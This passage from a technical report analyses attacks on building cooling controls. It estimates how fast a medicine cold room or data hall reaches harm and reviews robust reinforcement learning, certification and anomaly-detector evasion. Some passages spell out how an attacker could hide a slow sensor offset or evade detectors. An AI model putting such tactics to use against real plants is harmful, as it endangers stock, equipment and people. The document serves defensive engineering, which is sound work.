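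Lifts and room pressure leave even less time. A lift moving at 1 m/s covers 20 cm in 0.2 s, which is enough to trip or trap someone at the door. If a well-sealed 40 m³ isolation room receives 10 litres of air a second more than it loses, its pressure rises by about 25 Pa every second, by the gas law. The 2.5 Pa margin in the American guidance would disappear in a tenth of a second. Real rooms leak, which limits how far the pressure rises but doesn't slow it down. In practice, most of the delay comes from the dampers and fans, which respond more slowly than the air.

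### Deriving the time to harm

The cold room is much slower, and a simple model is enough to estimate its time to harm. Heat enters in proportion to the gap between the room's temperature T and the temperature it would eventually reach, Teq:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{eq} - T}{\tau}$$

Here τ is the thermal time constant, 10 hours. If the room starts at T0, its temperature after a time t is

$$T(t) = T_{eq} - (T_{eq} - T_0)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

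Setting T(t) equal to the limit and solving for t gives the time to harm:

$$t = \tau \ln\left(\frac{T_{eq} - T_0}{T_{eq} - T_{limit}}\right)$$

If the attacker switches off the refrigeration, the room warms from 4 °C towards its surroundings at 24 °C. It passes 8 °C after 10 × ln(20/16) = 2.23 hours, or 134 minutes. The room warms faster if the attacker forces the defrost heaters on, as in the French shops. If the heaters could hold the room 40 K above its surroundings, it would warm towards 64 °C and pass 8 °C after 10 × ln(60/56) = 0.69 hours, or 41 minutes.

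The other two cases begin with the hidden 1.5 K offset from the second threat statement, this time in the warm direction, so the room is already at 5.5 °C. Losing the refrigeration then leaves 87 minutes, and forcing the heaters on leaves 26.

| Attack | Starting temperature | Room tends to | Time to harm | After an 80-minute response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration off | 4 °C | 24 °C | 134 min | 54 min to spare |
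| Refrigeration off, after a hidden offset | 5.5 °C | 24 °C | 87 min | 7 min to spare |
| Defrost heaters on | 4 °C | 64 °C | 41 min | 39 min too late |
| Defrost heaters on, after a hidden offset | 5.5 °C | 64 °C | 26 min | 54 min too late |

With the offset, the attacker uses up 47 of the original 134 minutes before anyone has a reason to look, leaving 87. The room doesn't warm any faster, because it still takes 47 minutes to go from 4 °C to 5.5 °C with its refrigeration off.

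These figures are estimates for a well-stocked room. The time to harm is proportional to τ, and the stock supplies much of the room's heat capacity. If the room were half empty and τ fell to 5 hours, the time to harm after losing refrigeration would be only 67 minutes. The model also assumes the whole room is at a single temperature, so a box next to the heater would pass 8 °C earlier than calculated.

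The same formula applies to freezing. If the compressor ran without stopping and could eventually bring the room down to −16 °C (an assumption, since this depends on the plant), the room would drop below 2 °C after 63 minutes. That is less than half the time the room takes to get too warm with the refrigeration off.

### Comparing it with the response

Suppose the cold room's detector takes a reading every five minutes, waits 15 minutes to confirm that something is wrong, and then calls a technician, who needs 60 minutes to arrive and fix it. The whole process takes up to 80 minutes, which is fast enough when the refrigeration is off but too slow when the heaters are on.

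The confirmation period reduces false alarms. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so if 1% of them looked suspicious by chance, a detector that reacted to each one would call the technician about three times a day. Even instant detection would not leave enough time for the technician, who needs 60 minutes when only 41 or 26 are available. Only an automatic response, such as a cut-out that disconnects the heater, is fast enough. If it acted as soon as the detector had confirmed the problem, after 20 minutes, it would have six minutes to spare in the worst case.

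The calculation also assumes that the first reading after the attack starts already looks abnormal. That is reasonable if the detector monitors whether the compressor is running, but many alarms go off only at a set temperature. With the refrigeration off, the room takes 63 minutes to warm from 4 to 6 °C and another 71 to reach 8 °C, so an alarm set at 6 °C leaves too little time for an 80-minute response. The alarm would have to go off at 5.7 °C or below.

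The hidden offset makes a true 5.7 °C read as 4.2 °C. To catch this, an alarm on the same sensor would have to go off at 0.2 K above the setpoint, and a compressor that lets the temperature swing by half a degree would set it off repeatedly. The 87-minute case therefore requires a second sensor or other evidence, such as the compressor's power use.

The technician may also take longer than an hour. According to Security Sales & Integration's *Inside the 2025 Edition of NFPA 72, Part 5* (2025), the code allows four hours for servicing a carbon monoxide detector or system after an alarm or trouble signal. This rule covers servicing equipment, not rescuing people or stock, but a maintenance contract with a similar deadline would be too slow for all four of the cold room's cases.

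### How quickly data halls overheat

Operators' records of cooling failures in data halls are a good check on this kind of estimate. The servers give off so much heat that Teq is far above any limit and the temperature at first rises almost linearly, so the time to harm is roughly the gap to the limit divided by the rate of rise. When all seven chillers failed at the Irish company Hosting365, the temperature rose by about 2 °C a minute and parts of the hall passed 40 °C within 15 minutes, according to Data Center Knowledge's *How Much Time, Once the Cooling Fails?* (2008). At that rate, a hall would warm from 22 to 32 °C in five minutes. The cold room starts warming at 2 K an hour, 60 times more slowly.

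Models give similar figures for dense halls. Lin, Zhang and VanGilder, in *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, simulated a small hall with 400 kW of equipment and found that the whole hall was too hot after about five minutes. In another of their examples, the chiller took 12 minutes to restart. Liquid-cooled equipment may have even less time. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* says a high-power chip can reach its temperature limit in under a second once the coolant stops, and Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) says dense AI systems reach critical temperatures in seconds. Both companies sell equipment for this problem, so they have an interest in reporting short times, but a chip does have very little mass to absorb heat.

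A deliberate test published in 2018 gave much longer times. Tradat, Puvvadi and colleagues stopped the cooling fan that supplied an enclosed aisle of servers in a university laboratory, while the servers went on producing 88 kW of heat. With the aisle's doors shut, the air entering three closely monitored servers reached 27 °C after 20 to 40 minutes. It reached 32 °C at only one of them, after 44 minutes. When the researchers repeated the test and opened the doors five minutes in, the air reached 27 °C in 9 to 14 minutes, because the servers drew warm air from the room instead of cool air from under the floor. This was a mild failure, since only the fan stopped and the cooling coil was still somewhat cold.

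The choice of sensor mattered as much as the doors did. With the doors shut, one server's built-in sensor passed 27 °C after six minutes, while a sensor just outside the server took 40 minutes. Hot air circulating inside the case was warming the built-in sensor, and the processor temperatures were consistent with the outside sensor. Anyone measuring a time to harm should therefore check the reading against the temperature of whatever the heat would damage. In the cold room, that means putting a probe among the medicines.

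Real incidents also show how slow a response can be. On 15 July 2026 a voltage dip knocked a chiller controller offline at a data centre in the Netherlands, and the chilled-water pumps stopped and could not restart. According to Google Cloud's timeline (2026), one storage system reported a high temperature after eight minutes and the storage clusters shut themselves down after 68, but Google's engineers received the alert about the hall's temperature only after 80. The hall reached 44 °C after 125 minutes, and the cooling had fully recovered after 281, once staff had switched the pumps to manual. The chillers had power throughout, so losing one controller was enough to stop the cooling, and an attacker could have caused the same loss.

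In August 2023, a voltage sag stopped five chillers at a Microsoft data centre in Sydney, and the time to recover ran out before the servers reached their limit. The chilled water had already become too warm for staff to restart the chillers by hand, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. The decision to shut down two halls came almost three hours after the sag, according to Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023). Switching off the servers let the water cool enough for the chillers to start again. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft's slow outage recovery in Sydney due to insufficient staff on site* reports that Microsoft had as few as three people on site that night and said this was too few to restart the chillers in time. They were already in the building, whereas the cold room's technician has to travel.

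An owner should check whether their own plant limits how often equipment can restart. BCOOLER had a rule against switching chillers on and off more than once every two hours, to protect them from wear. If an attacker tricked a controller with such a rule into switching a chiller off, the chiller could stay off for two hours, most of the cold room's 134 minutes, unless something overrode the rule.

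### What each defence costs at run time

Adversarial training adds no time to the control cycle, because the network stays the same size and the extra computing happens during training, when projected gradient descent searches for attacks. An anomaly detector adds one more model to evaluate in each cycle. Randomised smoothing needs much more computing in each cycle, because it runs the model on hundreds or thousands of noisy copies of the input and combines the outputs to get a statistical guarantee.

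If one evaluation of a small network takes 0.2 ms, 1,000 evaluations take 0.2 s. This is less than 0.1% of a five-minute cycle, so computing time is no reason to reject smoothing for a supervisory controller of this kind. But 0.2 s is 20 times the length of a 10 ms cycle, which has room for only 50 evaluations even if the controller runs nothing else.

Smoothing takes much longer for a controller that searches through possible actions. BCOOLER scores up to 100,000 candidate actions before each decision. At 0.2 ms each, one after another, that takes 20 s, a third of the one minute available. Smoothing the whole decision with 1,000 noisy copies would take 20,000 s, or over five and a half hours. Even if evaluating candidates in parallel made this a hundred times faster, it would still take 200 s. To use smoothing with this design, an owner would have to search fewer actions or use far fewer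 copies, and fewer copies give a weaker guarantee.

### Old controllers and the cloud

Many installed controllers have too little memory or processing power to run any neural network, but they can still do simple arithmetic. Pasikhani and colleagues suggest having the controller itself check how fast a value changes against a limit. In the cold room, the limit could be half a degree between readings, because the average temperature rises by at most 6 K an hour even with the heaters on. However, an open door might trip this check, and an attacker who knows the limit can stay below it by introducing the 1.5 K offset gradually over just 15 minutes.

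The alternative is to run the models on a separate computer in the building or in the cloud. A 100 ms network delay makes no difference to a five-minute cycle, but it lasts ten cycles of a 10 ms controller, so the fast loops have to stay local. In Google DeepMind's system, for example, the cloud chooses the actions and the local control system checks them before carrying them out.

Lost connections are a bigger problem for supervisory control than ordinary delay. An hour without the cloud means 12 missed decisions, and if the last setpoint received was bad, a local controller that keeps it will hold it for the whole hour. The local controller therefore needs a deadline after which it stops waiting and a safe setting to return to. BCOOLER needed a similar fallback because its constraints sometimes conflicted and left it with no permitted action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*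 (2026) reports that it then hands control back to the building's existing control sequence. An attacker who can delay messages could force that handover at will, so the owner has to check that the older controls are still safe with their present settings.

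## Making a learned controller robust to falsified sensor readings

In the cold room's second threat statement, the attacker can shift one temperature reading by up to 1.5 K for a whole night. With a good thermostat, the room's temperature would drift by the same 1.5 K. A learned controller that overreacts to false readings could let it drift further, while one that also uses other inputs, such as the compressor's power use, might reduce the drift. The result depends on how the designers state the problem, what actions they allow, what attacks they train on and how the controller treats a doubtful reading.

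### The state-adversarial problem

Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the controller receives the building's true state s at each step. The controller chooses an action a, the building moves to a new state, and the controller earns a reward r. Zhang et al. (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary that replaces s with a false state ν(s), which must come from a set of allowed readings B(s). The controller acts on ν(s), but the building's next state still depends on s. In the cold room, the true temperature might be 5.5 °C while the controller receives a reading of 4 °C.

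The controller has to earn as much as it can against the worst adversary of this kind:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu(s)\in B(s)}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t))$$

Here π is the controller's rule for choosing actions. The sum is the return, the total reward over the run, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. The evasion formula for a single output finds the change that does the most immediate damage, whereas this adversary minimises the whole sum, so it can falsify readings slightly for hours to set up a large loss. For the cold room, B(s) contains every state in which the reported temperature is within 1.5 K of the true one and all other inputs are correct.

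*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) points out that "robust reinforcement learning" can also refer to a different problem. In that problem, the sensor readings are true but the building behaves worse than expected, for example because someone has propped the cold room's door open.

A controller can fail the state-adversarial test because its neural network's output jumps when its input changes slightly, or because it keeps the system where a small error is dangerous. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these two reasons with a valley crossed by a short, narrow bridge and a long, wide one. A traveller with poor judgement may fall off either bridge, which corresponds to the first reason. In thick fog, even a steady traveller should take the wide bridge, because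 the narrow one leaves little room for error. In the cold room, a controller could save electricity by holding 7 °C, but a reading 1.5 K too low would then take the room to 8.5 °C, above the upper limit. Holding 5 °C, midway between the limits, corresponds to taking the wide bridge.

Zhang et al. mainly addressed neural network controllers whose actions change sharply when their sensor readings change slightly. They proved a limit on how much an attack can reduce performance. The limit depends on how much the controller's choice of action varies within B(s), the set of readings an attacker can substitute for the true state s, so they trained controllers to vary less. According to Nakanishi and colleagues, this work offered no practical way to build an adversary that plans ahead, and stronger attacks still defeated the resulting controllers.

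### Alternating training with a learned adversary

Alternating training with a learned adversary (ATLA) fills that gap by training the adversary with reinforcement learning as well. It repeats two steps:

1. Freeze the controller and train the adversary. The adversary receives the true state, its action is a change to the readings within the allowed set, and its reward is the negative of the controller's.
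2. Freeze the adversary and train the controller on the readings that the adversary falsifies.

Freezing one side turns the other side's task into an ordinary learning problem. While the controller is frozen, for instance, the adversary trains in a fixed environment made up of the building and the controller. Training stops when further rounds bring little improvement. In the cold room, an adversary trained this way might learn that lowering the reading just before a defrost does more harm than lowering it at other times. An attack designed only to change the controller's next action would not take this difference into account.

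The method needs about twice as many simulated steps as ordinary training. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the extra steps by computing the adversary from the controller's estimates of future reward, which could help where the building simulator is slow.

A controller trained with an adversary may learn to resist only that kind of attack. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) compared controllers for simulated robots trained with two adversaries. The stronger adversary first selects a direction in which to push the controller's action, then calculates the false readings that push it that way. Controllers trained with it lost comparatively little performance against the weaker adversary, but those trained with the weaker one lost more against the stronger. A building owner should therefore ask the supplier which attack it used in adversarial training, and test the controller with a different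 one.

### What happened in CityLearn

Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) report the most relevant test of ATLA in a building in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained a controller to charge and discharge one home's battery in CityLearn, a simulator of buildings connected to the electricity grid. The controller makes a decision every hour from 31 inputs, which come largely from records of Californian homes. *The ART of CityLearn* (Broda-Milian, 2024) divides these inputs into six for time, 17 for weather and eight for the building.

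CityLearn scores a home's electricity consumption relative to what it would be with no controller, so 1.0 means no benefit and lower is better. Without an attack, the controller scored 0.88. White-box attacks designed to cause any wrong action changed about 99% of its actions, yet the score rose only to 0.91 or 0.93, depending on the attack, so the controller still saved electricity.

A targeted attack did far more damage, with consumption reaching 3.27. The researchers trained a second agent to waste as much electricity as possible, then falsified the inputs so that the victim copied that agent. But this attack shifted temperature readings by several degrees at every step, so anyone who looked at them would have noticed.

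### Why changed actions are a poor measure of harm

The battery controller chose among 20 levels of charging and discharging, and an attack that moved it from one level to the next counted as a success. Such a change left the battery with slightly more or less energy for an hour, which hardly matters. To do real damage, an attacker has to reverse the decision, so that the battery charges when it should discharge.

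Broda-Milian and colleagues built an attack that groups all the charging actions together and all the discharging actions together, then searches for a false input that moves the controller from one group to the other. With a budget of 0.05, ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) reversed 27% of the decisions of a controller with continuous actions, and consumption was 1.02. With the same budget, the new attack reversed 95.7% of the decisions, which raised consumption to 1.24.

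The timing of the changed decisions matters as much as their direction. A cold-room controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. An attacker who keeps the compressor off for 27 decisions in a row changes only 9% of them, but the room warms past 8 °C. An attacker who delays every compressor start by five minutes might change more decisions over the day, but the room would warm by less than 0.2 K each time.

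Even the drop in a controller's reward can be a misleading measure of how harmful an attack is. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) attacked a learned controller that keeps voltages within 5% of their proper value on a simulated electricity network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the gradient, cut the reward from −7.1 to −23.3. PGD cut it only to −20.0 but caused 5,437 voltage violations, compared with 3,000 under FGSM. Tests of the cold room should therefore report the time spent below 2 °C or above 8 °C and the most extreme temperature reached.

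### Discrete and continuous actions

Broda-Milian and colleagues then tested an attack designed to be inconspicuous. They cut the budget to 0.03, left the time inputs and solar generation unchanged, allowed only a tiny change to the net consumption reading, and kept every false input within its normal range. A statistical test could not distinguish the false readings from the true ones, but it detected the attack when applied to hour-to-hour changes in the readings.

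They ran this attack against three controllers. Two used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common learning algorithm, one with discrete actions and the other with continuous actions. The third used soft actor-critic (SAC), which works only with continuous actions. The table gives the increase in each score under attack.

| Controller | Electricity consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping (how sharply demand changes) |
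|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete actions | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.142 |
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.156 |
| SAC, continuous actions | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.123 |

Consumption rose only about a quarter to a third as much with discrete actions as with continuous ones. This is probably because a continuous output moves with every small change in the input, while a discrete choice stays the same until another action scores higher. Discrete actions had no such advantage in ramping, where SAC did slightly better. The comparison between the two PPO controllers is also imperfect, because the continuous one needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward to reach similar consumption.

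A second experiment supports the same conclusion. In a black-box attack, the researchers trained a substitute network on the victim's past inputs and actions and used it to compute the false readings. They needed a budget of about 0.13 to wipe out the discrete controller's savings, but only about 0.06 to wipe out SAC's. Random noise had no significant effect on the discrete controller even at 0.2, so a supplier who tests a controller only with random noise learns very little about how well it resists attacks.

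The discrete controller performed about as well as SAC after the same amount of training, so discrete actions are a sensible first choice for the cold room. The compressor is either on or off anyway, and the controller could choose its setpoint from a short list such as 4, 4.5 and 5 °C. The list would also limit the damage from falsified readings, because they could not make the controller choose a setpoint of 12 °C. However, the evidence comes from one simulated battery, and most of its inputs are weather and prices, which the controller's actions do not affect, whereas the most important input in the cold room depends directly on what the controller has just done.

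### Whether robust training is worth its cost

ATLA nearly eliminated the effect of the learned adversary in CityLearn and reduced the damage from every other attack tested. It also made the controller perform worse when it was not under attack, so the ATLA-trained controller still consumed more electricity than the conventional one under the untargeted attacks. ATLA helped most against the improved black-box attack, where the damage grew less than half as much as it did with the conventional controller. Broda-Milian and colleagues do not recommend ATLA in general for this task, though they think it might suit a large energy store whose failure could affect the grid.

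Some of that loss in performance may come from the attacks used in training. These could change most inputs by between 0.16 and 0.52 of their range, compared with 0.03 for the stealthy attack. A controller trained on outdoor temperatures that are wrong by a sixth of their range may learn to ignore outdoor temperature, and so lose useful information when the reading is correct.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a related effect with a simulated running robot. Controllers trained against attacks of one fixed strength were robust mainly at that strength, while training with random strengths made them robust to a wider range. Adapting the strength to the situation worked best. Their method estimates how much reward the controller could still earn from its current state under attacks of different strengths, and weakens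 the attack where a strong one would make recovery impossible. The best controller also performed well when it was not attacked. For the cold room, this would mean training with large offsets when the room is near 5 °C and smaller ones when it is already close to a limit.

Robust training does not always reduce performance. Chung and Zhang trained two more voltage controllers, one against FGSM and one against PGD. They trained each on the normal task for 1,000 episodes, then introduced attacks with a probability of one half. The PGD-trained controller had no voltage violations under either attack. The FGSM-trained one had none under FGSM but 257 under PGD, which again shows that training with the stronger attack is better. Both also earned slightly more reward than the ordinary controller on clean data. Zhang et al. likewise reported that robust controllers performed noticeably better in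 some of their environments.

One explanation is that the ordinary voltage controller was not very good even without an attack, causing 650 violations over 50 simulated days, and that false readings may have pushed the other controllers into situations from which they learned something useful. The attacker could also falsify only the voltage readings, so the battery levels and previous device settings remained correct. Zero violations in 50 days does not rule out occasional failures. If the days were independent, a controller that caused violations on as many as 6% of days would still have none in 50 days about one time in 20.

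Average performance is the wrong basis for deciding whether to use robust training in a safety function. Suppose the training adds €500 a year to the cold room's electricity bill and the stock is worth €200,000. The training pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of losing the stock by at least 0.25 percentage points. A second sensor may achieve the same for less, so the owner should compare the two before paying for either.

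### Planning for the worst reading

Model predictive control plans by comparing the predicted results of possible actions. Designers can make it robust to false readings by including them in the calculation, so it does not need adversarial training.

Tian, Sun and Qiao (2023), in *Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems*, did this for a simulated building that sells flexibility to the electricity grid. The grid operator sends a target for power use every five minutes, and the controller adjusts the airflow every 30 seconds to follow it. The attacker falsifies the temperatures of the room and of the supply air, but stays within the values that a widely used set of fault-detection rules accepts. The robust controller solves

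$$\min_{u}\;\max_{(\mathbb{P},\mathbb{Q})\in\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\left(P_t-P_t^{\mathrm{ref}}\right)^2\right]$$

where u is the airflow, P_t is the power the building uses and P_t^ref is the target. ℙ and ℚ describe how the two false temperatures might be distributed, and 𝒮 is the set of distributions that would probably escape detection. The researchers converted this two-level problem into a single minimisation, which took 6.3 seconds on average.

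The ordinary controller's typical tracking error was 0.92 kW with true readings and 9.76 kW under attack. The robust controller's error under the same attack was 2.64 kW, which is 73% lower. In a more detailed physical simulation the reduction was 71%, and the room stayed comfortable in both tests. However, the attacker in the test stayed within the limits that the defender had assumed. The researchers also dropped the worst case because it made the controller too cautious. The method therefore protects average performance over a plausible range of attacks, and a single well-chosen sequence of readings could do more damage.

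The cold room is simple enough that a designer can plan for the worst case by subtraction. If the reading can be wrong by up to 1.5 K either way, the true temperature stays between 2 and 8 °C as long as the reading stays between 3.5 and 6.5 °C. The compressor's half-degree swing narrows the range for the setpoint to between 4 and 6 °C, so the present setpoint of 4 °C is at the lower limit. A designer can give a learned controller the same margin by penalising any reading outside 3.5 to 6.5 °C during training.

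### Replacing a reading that looks wrong

A controller may also estimate what the temperature should be and use the estimate when the sensor seems to have failed. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system, built from three neural networks. The first predicts the current temperature from the previous 20 minutes of readings and control actions. The second compares the prediction with the sensor's reading and selects the more believable value. The third, a learned controller, receives only the selected value.

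The fault-tolerant system was tested on simulated buildings in a Californian August, with sensor readings replaced by random values between 10 and 40 °C. In a single-zone building with an 80% chance of a fault every minute, the temperature was outside the comfort range 11.2% of the time under an ordinary learned controller and 0.2% of the time under the fault-tolerant system. Without faults, the two performed about equally well.

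Longer faults were harder to handle because the predictor relies on recent readings, and a long fault contaminates more of them. In a four-zone building where each fault lasted five minutes, the worst zone was outside the comfort range 18% of the time even with the fault-tolerant system, compared with 43% without it.

This is worrying for the cold room. A jump to a random value between 10 and 40 °C is easy to recognise, but the attacker in the threat statement would add 1.5 K to the reading slowly and keep it there. After 20 minutes, every reading in the predictor's history would be false, and its estimate would agree with the sensor. Xu and colleagues note that a cyber-attack could cause the faults they simulated, but they did not design any fault to beat the system. The design is a good defence against a broken sensor and crude attacks, but it would be stronger if the prediction drew on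 something the attacker cannot reach, such as the compressor's power use or a probe among the medicines.

### Robustness to unusual weather

Suppliers may also call a controller robust because it copes with heat waves. This is useful, but it is different from robustness to falsified readings. In a heat wave, the building gains more heat, so the controller should respond strongly to the high outdoor temperature reading. If an attacker has falsified that reading, the building gains no extra heat and the same response is a mistake.

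*Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, by Jang, Yan and colleagues, searches for weather in which the controller's estimates of future reward are most uncertain, and trains the controller in it. The method penalises weather that differs too much from the normal pattern, which keeps the training conditions close to realistic. The controller did 9% better than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in normal weather, and 3% better on average across normal weather and five extreme patterns. Choosing the training weather at random gave no such benefit, perhaps because much of it was unrealistic. This fits the suspicion that ATLA's oversized attacks in CityLearn caused some of the harm.

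None of these tests included falsified readings. Training on extreme weather could help an attacker, because a controller that has learned to react strongly to a reported heat wave will also react strongly to a false report of one. An owner needs separate results for robustness to extreme weather and robustness to falsified readings.

### Certifying one decision by randomised smoothing

All the evidence so far comes from tests, and a better attack may succeed where the tested ones failed. Certification rules out every attack up to a given size, including unknown ones. Randomised smoothing does this for a controller that chooses from a list of actions, and it treats the network as a black box, so it works for a network of any size or structure.

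The noise it adds to each copy of the inputs follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the action that occurs most often among the copies wins. If noisy copies produce that action with a probability of at least p, where p is more than a half, then no change to the inputs smaller than R can alter the choice:

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The formula works because an attack of size d only shifts the distribution of noisy copies by d. The worst case is a flat boundary, perpendicular to the shift, between the winning action and the rest. The winning action's probability then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above a half as long as d is smaller than R.

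With σ = 0.05 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is about 0.116. This can't be compared directly with the stealthy attack's budget of 0.03, because the budget limits the change to each input separately, while R limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker who changes k inputs by 0.03 each makes a total change of 0.03√k.

| Inputs changed by 0.03 | Total change | Within R = 0.116? |
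|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | Yes |
| 15 | 0.116 | Yes, barely |
| 23 | 0.144 | No |
| 31 | 0.167 | No |

The stealthy attack in CityLearn changed about 23 inputs by up to 0.03, so this certificate would not cover that attack at full strength. To cover all 31 inputs with the same p, the designer would have to raise σ to about 0.072, and the controller would have to make good decisions from noisier inputs. The designer also has to estimate p by sampling, and concluding with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99 takes 688 noisy copies that all produce the same action.

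The noise is a bigger problem in the cold room. On a sensor that spans 50 K, σ = 0.05 is a standard deviation of 2.5 K, so more than a quarter of the noisy copies of a 4 °C reading would fall outside the permitted range of 2 to 8 °C. An R of 0.116 on that one input is equivalent to 5.8 K. A controller with this certificate at 4 °C would take the same action at 9.7 °C, which would make it useless as a thermostat. If the compressor should switch on at 4.5 °C and off at 3.5 °C, the certified radius at 4 °C can't be more than half a degree.

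Smoothing therefore suits inputs that should have only a modest effect on the decision, such as prices, humidity and weather forecasts. A designer can add more noise to those inputs and much less to the room temperature, which gives each input its own certified range. The temperature reading needs a margin or a second source of information.

### Certifying one decision by bound propagation

Bound propagation uses the network's parameters instead of random samples. It replaces each input with an interval containing every value the attacker could report, then calculates which values each layer could produce. For a unit that computes 3a − 2b, a change of up to 0.01 in each input can shift the result by at most 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.05. If the unit normally gives 0.24, its interval is 0.19 to 0.29. Many networks then set negative values to zero, and the method does the same to any negative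 end of the interval. The last layer gives an interval for each action's score. If the chosen action's lowest possible score is above every other action's highest possible score, the attacker cannot change the choice.

This matches the way a threat model states the budget, because each input has its own limit. The resulting proof has no sampling error and holds even if the attacker changes all the inputs at once.

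Simple interval arithmetic produces intervals that are too wide. Suppose two units both copy the same input and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but if the input can change by 0.01, interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.02 to 0.02 because it treats the two units as independent. Over several layers, these errors build up until the method can prove nothing, even about a robust controller. Tighter versions bound each unit with linear functions of the inputs, which takes more computation. Nakanishi and colleagues describe a robust training method that uses calculations of this type to estimate the worst action an attacker could cause, so it does not need to train an adversary.

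Building controllers have an advantage here because their neural networks are small. An example network in Broda-Milian's thesis has 31 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units each and 10 outputs, or about 77,000 parameters. Image classification networks often have millions, so the poor scaling that NIST warns about matters less for building controllers.

### From one decision to a whole day

Either kind of certificate covers one decision at one set of readings. If the certificates held for every decision in a day, the attack would have no effect, because the controller would take the same actions as it would with true readings, and conditions in the room would be the same.

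In practice, certification will leave gaps. A controller that switches a compressor on and off will regularly receive readings at which the two choices are almost tied, and the certified radius there is close to zero. If the attacker changes the action at one of those moments, the room's true temperature departs from its normal course, and certificates calculated in advance for normal readings may not apply to the temperatures that follow.

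With randomised smoothing, the risk of error also accumulates over repeated decisions. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a day's 288 decisions is 25%. Fixing this takes fairly little computation. Raising the number of noisy copies per decision from 688 to 1,251 would bring the chance of any error in the day below 0.1%, provided the controller still gives the same output for every copy.

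Small permitted changes can also add up. For a controller with a continuous output, a certificate usually limits how far the output can move instead of proving that it stays the same. Suppose it guarantees that an attack cannot reduce the cooling by more than 20% at any step. To hold 4 °C, the refrigeration must balance the heat entering across a 20 K gap. With 20% less cooling it can balance only a 16 K gap, so the room drifts towards 8 °C and reaches about 7.6 °C after a day. A sound controller would respond to the rising temperature by increasing the cooling, but a single-step certificate does not prove that it will. Proving it requires closed-loop verification, which analyses the controller and the room together.

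## Protecting anomaly detectors from evasion and from corrupted training data

If nobody can prove that a learned controller will keep the cold room within its limits, the owner needs a way to notice when it doesn't. An anomaly detector can do this, and it may also catch unforeseen breakdowns and attacks. But attackers can fool a detector too, either by sending it readings that look normal or by corrupting the data it learns from. In most published tests, learned detectors did badly against an attacker who knew how they worked. For the cold room, simply comparing readings with those from a second, separately wired sensor gives a firmer guarantee than a learned detector does.

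### How a reconstruction-based detector works

A reconstruction-based detector is a neural network that learns to reproduce its inputs. It trains only on readings from normal operation, which suits buildings because few owners have recordings of attacks. A narrow middle layer usually prevents the network from copying the readings, so it has to learn how they relate to each other. In the cold room, the temperature rises while the compressor is off and falls while it runs. A steady 4 °C from a room whose compressor has been off for two hours matches nothing in the training data, so the network reproduces it badly.

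The detector averages the squared errors over its n inputs:

$$E=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i-\hat{x}_i\right)^2$$

Here x_i is a reading and x̂_i is the network's reconstruction of it. The detector raises an alarm when E, averaged over the last few readings, exceeds a threshold θ. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on a detector for which 99.5% of the errors on the training data lie below θ.

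A detector that averages errors across 200 cold rooms can miss a problem in one of them, because that room's temperature error counts only 1/200 as much as it would in a detector for that room alone. Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, avoid this by dividing each sensor's error by the largest error that sensor produced in training. Their detector raises an alarm when the largest of these ratios stays above a threshold for a set time.

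### What an attacker has to do to stay hidden

Evading an anomaly detector is harder than getting a photograph mislabelled. An attacker can usually change every pixel in a photograph, but in a plant may control only the sensors connected to one hacked controller. The false values then have to agree with the true ones from all the other sensors, and the attacker has to produce each one before the next reading is due.

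An attacker hiding from an anomaly detector has to reduce the model's error so that an abnormal plant looks normal, whereas most attacks on image classifiers increase it. Erba and colleagues therefore limit the number of sensors the attacker controls instead of the size of each change.

They tested three attacks on recordings from 82 sensors in WADI, a water-distribution testbed in Singapore. The replay attack repeats readings from an earlier day. The white-box attacker adjusts one reading at a time until the detector accepts the whole set. The black-box attacker knows only the general type of detector and trains a separate network on intercepted normal readings to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones. The table gives the detector's recall, which is the share of moments under attack that it flagged, rather than the share of whole attacks.

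| Sensors controlled, of 82 | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

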